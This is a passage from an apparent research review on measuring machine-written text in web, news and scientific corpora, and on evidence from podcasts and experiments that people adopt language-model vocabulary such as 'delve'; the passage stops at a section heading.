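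The share varied widely between newspapers. It was 1.7% at those with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, and it ranged from under 1% at some ownership groups to over 15% at others. By subject, it was highest for weather, at 27.7%, and much lower for war, crime and religion. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles from the same period. Guest writers wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces.

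The share of articles flagged was 31.0% in languages other than English and 8.0% in English. The web as a whole shows the reverse pattern. Most of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish and came from outlets in the United States, so they are weak evidence about newspapers in Spain or Mexico.

Russell and colleagues tested whether machine translation had caused the high non-English figure of 31.0%. They had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and ran the detector again. Translation usually lowered the AI score, and most human-written articles still counted as human, so translation probably doesn't explain the figure. But the translations were themselves machine-generated, so an audit of this kind can miss much of the machine-translated text that corpus builders also want to exclude.

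Estimates for Wikipedia also depend on whether a study counts new articles or existing ones. The Living Library's *The Rise of AI Generated Content in Wikipedia* summarises a 2024 study by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in which detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5 flagged over 5% of new English articles. They flagged smaller shares of new German, French and Italian articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2026) examined existing articles and estimated the impact of LLMs at about 1% in certain categories. A low figure is unsurprising because most of Wikipedia's text is older than ChatGPT.

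The measured share can also fall, as it has in one part of Wikipedia. Wiki Education, which runs programmes where students write articles, checked 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. The organisation began to intervene in mid-2025, and its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports that the flagged share in its student programme has fallen each term since then. Students may also have become better at disguising AI text, which would lower the flagged share too.

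### Choosing a figure for a corpus

This table summarises the main estimates and what each one counts.

| Audit | Texts counted | What counts as machine-written | Corrected for detector errors? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages of any age with enough text, August 2026 | Generated or edited | Yes | 23.6% (English only: 32.8%) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI | No | 10% |
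| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of AI | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | No | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly generated | No | 49.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Generated or mixed | No | 9.1% |

The treatment of edited text alone can change a result considerably. Without mixed articles, the newspaper figure would fall from 9.1% to 5.2%. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that people and models now write many articles together, so this problem is likely to grow. The audits are also not fully independent, because all those in the table use a Pangram detector and only Graphite gives equal weight to detectors from other companies. Pangram provided free or funded access for several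 of the audits, and some of its staff worked on the newspaper audit.

Government and university pages have the lowest machine-written share of the web sources covered here. But the .gov and .edu endings belong mostly to American institutions, so anyone collecting official texts from another country would first need to test a sample for machine-written text.

For a newspaper corpus, the choice of papers matters most. If machine-written text makes up the same share of words as of articles, a word with an overuse ratio of 10 would appear about 15% too often in a corpus of large US papers and 84% too often in one of smaller papers. Both figures are probably too high for the summer of 2025, since people wrote part of each mixed article. They may be too low for 2026, because newspapers' use of AI was still rising. Corpus builders could also reduce the machine-written share by leaving out opinion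 pieces, but the corpus would then provide less evidence of how people argue.

The machine share of a general web corpus depends on whether the corpus includes old pages. If it takes every English page with enough text from a 2026 snapshot, the share should be about 33%, and a word with an overuse ratio of 10 would appear about four times as often as in human writing. Correcting that word's count with Pew's 10% instead would mean dividing by only 1.9, which would leave the count at about twice its true value. For a monitor corpus that adds only new web pages, the share is probably higher, between the 35% of Dolezal and colleagues and Graphite's 50%, depending on how many of its sources are commercial sites.

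## Word-frequency changes in published writing

Scientific papers give the most detailed record of recent changes in vocabulary, because databases hold millions of dated abstracts written in a fairly uniform style. Since 2023, the frequency of words that language models overuse has risen sharply in these abstracts. The frequency of the same kinds of words has risen far less in news writing.

### The excess-vocabulary method

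Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues wanted to measure this rise without having to guess which models scientists use or how they prompt them. Their method, in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapts an idea from studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then projected that share forward:

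expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (rise from 2021 to 2022)

Excess use is the observed share minus the expected share. If the share fell from 2021 to 2022, the calculation uses a rise of zero, which helps avoid overstating the excess.

For "potential", the excess was 5.2 percentage points. If people writing without models would have used the word at the projected rate, models must have helped with at least 5.2% of the abstracts. The true figure could be much higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using "potential", and some of the abstracts it rewrites would have contained the word anyway.

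Groups of words give a higher minimum estimate than single words. In 2024, the share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 less common style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate group of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", the gap was 13.4 points. The average, 13.5%, is the study's minimum estimate for 2024. These figures come from the final version, published in *Science Advances* in July 2025, and replace the gaps of about 11 points in the 2024 preprint.

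The pandemic is also the standard comparison for the size of the change. At its peak in 2021, the gap for a group of four words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") was 6.9 points, about half the gap for the model-associated words in 2024. Almost all the words with unusual growth during the pandemic related to a particular subject, such as "respiratory" or "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 such words were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject, and two thirds of those were verbs. "Underscores", for example, was 14 times as common as expected, an increase that a new research topic would not normally cause.

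### Estimates for 2025

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, extended the method to the end of 2025. They used the full text of about 1.2 million open-access papers and projected each word's share from data for 2018 to 2022.

They also found a way to raise the minimum. "These" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the projection was 33%, so the simple gap is 17 points. But a third of the abstracts that models helped with would have contained "these" anyway. Even if every assisted abstract contained the word, 100 of them could add only 67 to the count. The minimum is therefore:

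(observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share) = (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.25, or 25%

Not every assisted abstract contains "these", so Holzwarth and colleagues combined enough marker words that nearly every assisted text should contain at least one. The minimum should then be close to the true share, and they treat it as an estimate of that share.

| Text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
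|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Random 255-word passages from full papers | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89% is the share of papers with signs of model assistance anywhere in the text. A paper counts even if its authors used a model on only one paragraph, so this figure is not a suitable value for the machine share, α, in the mixture formula. The 40% for short passages is a better guide, although models may have changed only some of the words in those passages.

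The estimates depend heavily on the projection of how often marker words would appear in unassisted papers. For one set of 251 marker words, the share of full papers containing at least one rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate from this that 68% of papers had model assistance. That estimate implies that about 84% of unassisted papers would contain a marker word. If the share were 90% because people had started to use the words more in their own writing, the same data would give an estimate of only 50%. The team tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share of assisted papers to within two points, but the simulation used the correct human frequencies, so it didn't test the projection. Surveys offer some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey that the team cites, over 70% of respondents said that they used language models for help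 with writing.

Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. The estimate for 2025 was 85% for papers from South Korea and 28% for papers from the UK. To explain similar differences in 2024, Kobak's team suggested that native English speakers may use models as often as non-native speakers but delete more of the unnatural wording.

### "Delve" and the markers that kept rising

"Delve" became the best-known marker word and then largely disappeared from some kinds of scientific writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. The table shows the percentage of articles containing each word.

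| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| crucial | 29.8% | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| robust | 16.7% | 16.0% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| enhance | 28.1% | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

In all, 30 of the 80 terms became less common in 2025, while others continued to spread.

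*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" and its other forms rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. In the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. A linguist who saw only the counts for "delve" might conclude that the word was briefly fashionable among researchers, but models probably wrote many of the occurrences.

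Geng and Trotta attribute the fall to authors avoiding a word known as a sign of ChatGPT, and the timing supports them. The decline began in April 2024 in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. Other researchers had attributed it to GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't release that model until May. Authors could also have avoided such words while still using models. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use four of these words, it used them less but didn't stop completely. The timing is evidence only about the start of the decline, and changes in models could have contributed to the rest.

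*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) uses records of 1.8 million engineering journal articles from 2015 to 2025, about two thirds of them with usable abstracts. The combined frequency of 31 marker words rose slowly from 22.3 per 10,000 words in 2015 to 25.9 in 2022. By 2025 it had reached 55.4, about twice the projected 27.0. The monthly frequency peaked at 58.4 in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December.

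From the first half of 2025 to the second, use of "showcase" fell by 34% and "crucial" by 21%, while "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%. Cokyasar can't tell whether these shifts happened because the models changed or because authors used them differently. Pew's counts of marker words on the web also fell slightly a few months later.

These changes are large enough to matter for frequency norms. In Cokyasar's abstracts, "delve" rose from 0.7 to 8.1 occurrences per million words, or from 2.8 to 3.9 on the Zipf scale. "Underscore" rose from 3.8 per million in 2015–2022 to 107.5 in 2023–2025, or from 3.6 to 5.0 on the Zipf scale, which makes it about as common in engineering abstracts as "bedroom" is on British television.

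### What this means for fixed word lists

A list of marker words becomes less useful as authors and models change. Of 17 published markers that Kosch's team tested in CHI papers, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at that level in 2026. Lists also transfer poorly between fields. "Steadfast" hardly occurs in CHI papers, and "tapestry" peaked there in 1995, when researchers were writing about software called Tapestry.

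One response is to choose words that have attracted less attention. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* builds a new list partly from words that kept rising after March 2024, such as "crucial", "additionally" and "valuable". *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that "across", a word few readers would notice, was the most consistent marker in four collections of preprint abstracts. "Delve" rose and then fell in the same data.

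Common words give a weaker signal, however, because people already use them often. Cokyasar added seven words to the 24 he took from published lists. The seven, which include "significant", "furthermore" and "robust", made up 63% of all marker occurrences before ChatGPT. Their use rose 47% above its projected level, compared with 130% for the other 24. A list of common words may therefore stay useful for longer but show a smaller rise for the same amount of machine-written text.

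Researchers can also track words that models underuse. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" were still declining in arXiv abstracts at the end of 2024. An author can easily delete "delve" from a draft, but few would think to restore an "is" that a model had removed, and making it fit naturally would take more work.

### News writing in 34 languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English text. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), Juzek looked for similar changes in a public collection of sentences from news websites. The sample contained 298 million lines (7.1 billion tokens) from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024.

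To find each language's marker words, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020–2021 and split each one near the middle. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of an OpenAI model, received the first half and continued it. Juzek then compared a 12-token stretch of the continuation with the same length of the original second half, and counted how many stretches of each kind contained each word. With equal numbers of model and human stretches, the measure of overuse is:

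log prevalence ratio = ln[(model count + 0.5) ÷ (human count + 0.5)]

The added 0.5 prevents division by zero when a word never occurs in the human text. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 model continuations and 16 human ones, so its log ratio is ln(5,180.5 ÷ 16.5), or 5.75, which means the model used it about 314 times as often. Juzek ignored words with a model count below 20 because small counts give unreliable ratios.

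Many of the overused words had similar meanings across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in 24 of the 34 languages, including German *betonen*, Dutch *benadrukken* and Turkish *vurgula*. Nouns such as "importance" appeared on 20 lists and adjectives such as "innovative" on 18. This may be because developers train models mostly on English, and preferences learned in English carry over to words with similar meanings in other languages.

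The choice of model affects the lists, though. Rankings from GPT-4.1 mini correlated at 0.92 with those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which people were using during the period, but at only 0.46 with those from Google's Gemini, so the lists are better evidence about OpenAI's models than about language models in general.

Juzek next took the 20 content words that the model most overused in each language and compared their frequency in real news before and after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of baseline words, which the model and people had used at similar rates, fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages and less frequent in eight.

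| Language | Change in the 20 marker words |
|---|---|
| Romanian | +88.9% |
| German | +70.8% |
| Czech | +49.7% |
| English | +25.5% |
| Korean | −22.2% |
| Japanese | −29.9% |
| Persian | −33.2% |

All 34 changes were statistically significant, but that means little with samples this large. The average is more informative, and it was fairly robust to the number of words included. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the rise was 9.9% and the baseline fell by 3.5%.

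The falls are harder to explain. People may use models less in those languages, or the mix of news sites may have changed. Juzek couldn't check whether the mix had changed, because the collection stores sentences in random order without recording where each came from. The same problem affects the rises, including the large ones.

Errors in the language-processing software may also have distorted some lists. Six of the ten most overused Spanish words are plural nouns, such as *testigos* ("witnesses") and *empresas* ("companies"), that the software should have reduced to the singular. According to the counts, all six never appear in the human text, which is implausible for such common news words and suggests that the software handled the model's text and the human text differently. Juzek acknowledges such artefacts in several languages. A linguist should inspect each list before anyone relies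 on its result.

### Why the rise in news is so much smaller than the laboratory ratio

GPT-4.1 mini used "emphasize" about 314 times as often as journalists did, but in real English news the word rose only from 17.9 to 25.7 occurrences per million (43%). By the mixture formula, a machine-written share of less than 0.2% would be enough to produce the whole rise. A 1% share would have made the word about four times as common.

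A machine share below 0.2% seems too low, given that a detector flagged 9.1% of articles in American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Those articles are somewhat later than Juzek's, but the laboratory ratio is more likely the problem, since finishing half a sentence is unlike the editing that most users ask for. Correcting the news count with that ratio and a realistic machine share would reduce the estimated human frequency of "emphasize" to almost nothing.

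The gap is smaller in science but still large. "Intricate" was 5.8 times as common as projected in engineering abstracts from 2023 to 2025, whereas the controlled comparison by Reinhart and colleagues found ratios from 27 to 129, depending on the model. Part of the gap exists because people still wrote much of the text in the abstracts.

Juzek offers one reason for the difference between the two fields. Scientists often write in a second language and have more use for a model's help, while most journalists are highly proficient in the language they publish in.

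### Is news vocabulary becoming more uniform?

If many writers use the same few models, their language could become more alike, a process researchers call homogenisation. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compares 33,020 articles from 2018 with 29,047 from 2024, all from the News on the Web corpus, after removing very common words such as "the".

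The share of words from Kobak's list of model-associated style words rose by half, from 0.230% to 0.347%. To test for homogenisation, the team measured vocabulary variety within each article in three ways. They also split each year's articles in two to see how much the scores varied by chance.

| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Difference between years | Variation within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR (variety in stretches of 50 words; higher is more varied) | 0.8801 | 0.8812 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
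| Maas (variety adjusted for length; lower is more varied) | 0.0147 | 0.0148 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| MTLD (how long a text continues before it becomes repetitive; higher is more varied) | 214 | 255 | 40 | 5 |

Two of the measures barely changed, and the third showed more variety, the opposite of what Fitterer and colleagues had expected. They conclude that the measurements show no homogenisation, and suggest that writing assistants may replace repeated words with synonyms, which would raise MTLD.

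The test may have missed homogenisation because all three measures describe variety within a single article, while homogenisation means that different articles become more alike. If every journalist adopted the same large set of synonyms, each article would score as varied even as the articles came to resemble one another. The study also has no data between 2018 and 2024, so even the rise in style words could have begun before ChatGPT.

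Kosch's study of CHI papers tested uniformity more directly, by measuring the share of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers from the same year. The share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small and began three years before the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT. Vocabulary within papers became more varied over the same period, as it did on one measure in news. Neither study supports a strong claim that published English has become more uniform. A similar test of shared phrases in news would be more informative than another measure of variety.

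Biomedical papers from different countries have become more alike, at least in their use of 251 marker words. In countries where most people are not native English speakers, the share of papers containing at least one of these words rose from 79% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, according to Holzwarth's team. In mostly English-speaking countries, it rose from 92% to 96%, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 13 percentage points to 1.

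### Earlier trends and changing topics

Some of the words and styles people associate with models were spreading before 2022. At CHI, long words became more common from about 2021, and a set of verbs typical of model-written titles began to appear more often around 2020. Kosch and colleagues conclude that models accelerated a change already under way. Juzek had news text going back to 2012 for ten languages, and in these some marker words may also have been rising slowly before increasing more sharply after 2022.

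A projection accounts for an earlier trend only if the trend would have continued in a straight line. Cokyasar tested this assumption with false ChatGPT release dates in November 2018, 2019 and 2020, using only data from before the real release. The marker words still rose 4% to 7% above the projections. An error of that size is small compared with the actual rise, which averaged 82% over 2023 to 2025. In news, where the average change was 15%, a similar error could account for a large part of the result.

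Control words are another check, but researchers must choose them carefully. Cokyasar used four formal words that don't appear on published marker lists, and together they fell 16% below their projection. "Moreover" accounted for about two thirds of their expected occurrences, and models seem to avoid that word, according to Thelwall and Kousha, so models may have caused part of the fall. The other three words, "vital", "holistic" and "state-of-the-art", stayed close to their projections, which is better evidence against a general move towards formal prose.

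Topics also change, and many recent papers are about language models and may quote their output. Kosch and colleagues compared CHI papers that mentioned language models in the abstract or introduction with those that didn't. In 2024, "delve" occurred 0.76 times per 10,000 words in papers that mentioned them and 0.59 times in the others, so quotation can't explain most of the rise. Cokyasar's model allows for a temporary shift between March 2020 and June 2021, when the pandemic disrupted research and publishing.

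Database faults can also look like language change. Databases often date an article to 1 January when only its year is known, and in Cokyasar's data this would have raised the frequency of marker words by 5% every January. The phrases that CHI papers from 2020 shared most often came from the publisher's copyright notice. Kobak's team removed similar material from 286,744 abstracts before counting words.

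### Whether a person or a model chose the word

Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish text that a model wrote or edited from text by people who have picked up the model's vocabulary. Juzek's news counts have the same limitation.

Clusters of marker words give a partial clue to how the words entered papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 1.3% of papers containing "delve" also contained "underscore" in 2022, compared with 59.3% in 2024. "Underscore" became nearly 12 times as common over those two years, which on its own would have raised the overlap to only about 15%. The much higher figure would be expected if models had written or edited whole passages, adding several marker words at once. However, researchers who read a lot of model output might also adopt several of its words together.

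Holzwarth and colleagues believe that people's own vocabulary changes more slowly than text that models edit directly, and that any effect on their estimates is small. They also note that some writers now avoid marker words, which would push the estimates the other way. Researchers can't determine the size of either effect from published text, because it rarely records how the author wrote it.

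## Speech studies and experiments on whether people adopt model wording

Unscripted speech is the best available test of whether people have adopted models' wording, because speakers can't paste in a model's sentence. If marker words become more common in such speech, people have most likely picked them up from models. In a written corpus, the same rise could come from contamination by model-written text.

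Prepared speech is a weaker test than conversation of whether people adopt model wording. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences. Words such as "significant" became more common in both, but a speaker may have used a model to write the slides or the script. The two main studies of adoption therefore use conversational podcasts.

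### Finding unscripted talk in podcasts

The larger study is *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which the team substantially expanded in July 2026. They started with 1,407,131 English episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They used software to identify the speakers in ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and kept episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges.

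Two people can also read from a script, so a second screen checked for hesitations, repetitions, corrections and filler words. Three coders who didn't know the purpose of the study rated 399 episodes on a scale from clearly scripted to clearly spontaneous. A classifier trained on these ratings was about 90% accurate on episodes it had not seen. The two screens left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of audio.

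The team also used a language model to find and remove unrelated uses from some word counts. Models use "swift" unusually often, for example, but a simple count includes mentions of Taylor Swift, the Swift programming language and the SWIFT banking network.

### Estimating what would have happened without ChatGPT

To identify the words that ChatGPT favours, Yakura and colleagues had three OpenAI models revise scientific abstracts and compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after. "Delve" had the highest score. They then used the synthetic control method, which economists developed to study events that affect a single place, such as a new law in one US state. The method builds a comparison from several unaffected places. Here the comparison for each word comes from other words:

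1. Exclude the 20 words closest in meaning. A speaker who starts saying "delve" may say "explore" less often, so ChatGPT could have affected "explore" too.
2. Keep only words that the models neither favour nor avoid much.
3. From these, choose the 100 words whose frequency followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
4. Give each word a weight so that the weighted average matches the path of "delve" as closely as possible. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.
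5. Apply the same weights after the release to calculate an expected frequency for "delve".

In symbols, the estimated effect in any month is:

gap = log10(observed frequency) − sum of [weight × log10(frequency of comparison word)]

Frequency here means the share of episodes that contain the word. For "delve", the largest weights went to "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). These words only need a history similar to that of "delve".

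The team then repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had affected that word instead. No comparison word departed from its expected path as much as "delve" did, relative to how well the method had fitted the earlier data. That gives a p-value of 1 in 101, about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce.

The comparison word "dose" is questionable because its use probably rose with the COVID-19 vaccines and then declined for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, which would make the expected frequency of "delve" too low. But because "dose" has a weight of 20%, even a halving of its use would lower the expected frequency by only 13%. Correcting for this would reduce the estimated rise in "delve" in science and technology podcasts from 44% to about 26%.

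### How much marker words rose in podcasts

The size of the rise depended heavily on the type of podcast. This table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below its expected level.

| Podcast category | December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |
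| Sports | −7% | −38% |

In the first period, only the results for science and technology and for business were statistically significant at the 5% level. The 9% rise in the general sample could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that English speakers as a whole took up the word.

Yakura's team also tested 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 that the models most favoured, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. The other eight declined, two of them by a credible amount. On average, the growth of the 36 words sped up by about 7% a year. The team reports that the typical word in this group peaked about 50% above its expected level, but the peak of a fluctuating series overstates the usual effect.

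The timing fits ChatGPT's release. When the team repeated the test using 28 earlier dates as the supposed release date, the same words showed almost no acceleration. Leaving out "delve" barely changed the average. The rise in "delve" was also nearly the same without the ten shows that used it most.

Words that the models avoid did not become less common. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), a paper on language evolution, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that there is evidence that people take up words from models, but argues that claiming a loss of diversity would require evidence that competing words are disappearing from human use.

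"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their expected levels, while "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. Newer models use "delve" less. When revising abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the odds that an abstract contained the word by a factor of about 380 and GPT-4o by a factor of 40, while GPT-5 lowered them slightly. If people had only stopped encountering "delve", their use of it should have returned to the expected level, so a fall to 35% below that level suggests that some speakers now avoid it. The fall is weaker evidence than the initial rise, because the expected level has to be projected more than three years ahead and the 95% range runs from 7% to 57% below it.

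### A smaller study with synonyms as a baseline

*Model Misalignment and Language Change*, by Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), uses a simpler design. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 popular science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after 2022. They looked for 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models and found 20 of them.

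Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common, two significantly. The weighted average rise was about 23%. For comparison, the team tracked 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". Of these, 42 rose and 45 fell, and the average rise of about 3% was not significant. A general move towards formal vocabulary should have raised the synonyms too.

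*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes this as the same convergence that Yakura's team found. The two studies agree on the overall direction of change but differ on several individual words. An asterisk in this table marks a significant change in the smaller study, and all the changes in the larger corpus were statistically credible.

| Word | Change in the 17 podcasts | Direction in the larger corpus |
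|---|---|---|
| surpass | +141%* | Up |
| boast | +140%* | Up |
| meticulous | +126% | Up |
| delve | +47% | Up, then down |
| showcase | +6% | Up |
| crucial | −25%* | Up |
| groundbreaking | −41% | Up |

Small counts explain some of the disagreement. Judging from the figures, "meticulous" occurred about 5 times before 2022 and 12 times afterwards, and "delve" about 31 and 50 times. Even the 47% rise in "delve" was not significant. The fall in "crucial" was significant, so it is harder to attribute to small counts.

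The mix of shows also changed, despite the equal numbers of episodes. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, because its episodes grew longer. That show often covers AI, so its larger share could partly explain the rise of words such as "surpass" and "align". Anderson's team warns that "align" may also reflect growing discussion of aligning AI with human values.

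They are also cautious about the cause, since many of the words were already spreading in writing before ChatGPT. They argue that researchers would have to follow individual speakers over time and record how much model text each one encounters to make a stronger claim.

### Could something other than uptake explain the rise?

In the master's thesis *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) argues that spontaneous speech is free from contamination because models can't generate or modify it. That is mostly true of live conversation, but podcast hosts may read out introductions, advertisements or questions that a model wrote.

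The screening in the larger study would miss some scripted speech. Episodes average 54 minutes, and both screens examined only the middle of each one, but the word counts appear to cover the whole episode. A scripted introduction promising to "delve into" a topic would therefore be counted. If 3% of episodes contained "delve" before ChatGPT, a 44% rise would add only about 1.3 episodes per hundred, and scripted introductions could account for many of them. Counting words only in the part of each episode that the screens examined would be a useful check.

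The decline of "underscore" is evidence against model-written scripts as the cause of the rise. Models overuse the word heavily, so their scripts should have made it more common. Instead, it was one of the few favoured words that credibly declined in the larger podcast corpus, while it became far more common in engineering abstracts, where models can write the text directly. Scripts could still be a cause, since they may use a less formal vocabulary than abstracts, but they are a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

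Since September 2024, Google's NotebookLM has been able to turn documents into podcasts with two artificial hosts who hesitate and use filler words. These episodes could pass both screens. They are unlikely to have affected the initial rise, which the team measured up to May 2024, but future studies of speech will need to exclude them.

Speech recognition can also distort the counts. Yakura's team found that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. The team therefore transcribed every podcast with the same model, which gets about 5% of words wrong. A constant error rate can't produce a jump in late 2022. Anderson's team used the podcasts' own transcripts when available, so changes in how publishers produce or edit transcripts could have affected its results.

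Existing trends are a smaller concern in the larger study, because its control words had to match each studied word's earlier trend in use. The effect of topics is harder to rule out, because people had begun to discuss "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT by early 2024, and an episode that mentions the word for that reason counts as using it. This can't explain the rise of "boast" or "meticulous", which people discussed far less.

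Podcasters are not typical speakers. They chose to speak in public, and those who cover science and technology probably read more model text than most people. Both studies also cover only English. They are good evidence that one group has adopted model wording, but they don't show how large the effect is in everyday conversation.

### Experiments on picking up words from a chatbot

The podcast data can't show how speakers acquired the words. To test one possible route, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Each participant saw six pictures and chatted with a chatbot based on GPT-4o to work out which one it was describing. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup" and "repair" or "fix", chosen at random for each participant.

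After each of 12 rounds, participants described the picture aloud. They used a given word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present. The figures were then 58% and 23%, so most of the effect lasted. When asked which of the two words they preferred, participants chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

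The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, since three minutes is very short compared with the months over which words spread. The task also encouraged repetition, because participants kept naming the same few objects and actions. The words were everyday words of similar formality, so the result may not apply to a word like "delve", which people might adopt because it sounds sophisticated or avoid because it sounds like AI.

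The experiment also didn't compare the chatbot with a human partner. People pick up words from each other in conversation too, and the team describes the effect as similar in size to those in studies of human dialogue. The result is therefore evidence that people pick up words from a chatbot much as they do from another person, but it doesn't show that chatbots influence vocabulary more than people do.

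*Mind the Style* (2026) compared two versions of a chatbot, one of which used more positive words, and found no clear evidence that participants adopted that vocabulary. This is compatible with the picture-game result because participants in that game had to name the same things the chatbot had just named, whereas ordinary conversation offers fewer chances to reuse a particular word. Still, the null result is a reason not to assume that every conversation with a chatbot changes how people speak.

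### Following the same writers over time

A study of lasting adoption of model wording would need repeated samples from the same people. Gan and colleagues' corpus, which contains four weeks of writing by 693 people, comes closest to meeting this need. Researchers can use it to test whether a person's unassisted writing moves towards the model's style and, because the writers come from five countries, whether national varieties of English become more alike.

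The first results concern the assisted texts, which had a more varied vocabulary but not more complex sentences. These results show the tool's effect on the text. Evidence that participants adopted the model's wording would have to come from what they wrote without help, and four weeks may be too short for a large change. Many participants had probably also used chatbots before the study, so their first unassisted texts may not be a clean baseline.

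Words that people type themselves can reflect a model's influence. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote with an AI assistant, and the topics it suggested also appeared in the passages they wrote on their own. Some participants described putting the suggestions into their own words. A record of keystrokes would correctly identify those words as human, but the person might have written about something else without the assistant. Topic affects vocabulary, so a corpus of verified human typing could still differ from one written without models.

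Models can also change human language by leading people to avoid wording that sounds like a model's. In Mezeklieva's experiment, participants edited a news article to make it read more like human writing and less like a model's, each starting from the previous person's version. They kept finding changes to make, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied. This may not happen outside the experiment, because the instructions told people to avoid sounding like a model and each chain of edits built on a single article. If it did, a linguist could see vocabulary narrowing in text that people wrote entirely themselves.

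### Separating uptake from contamination in written corpora

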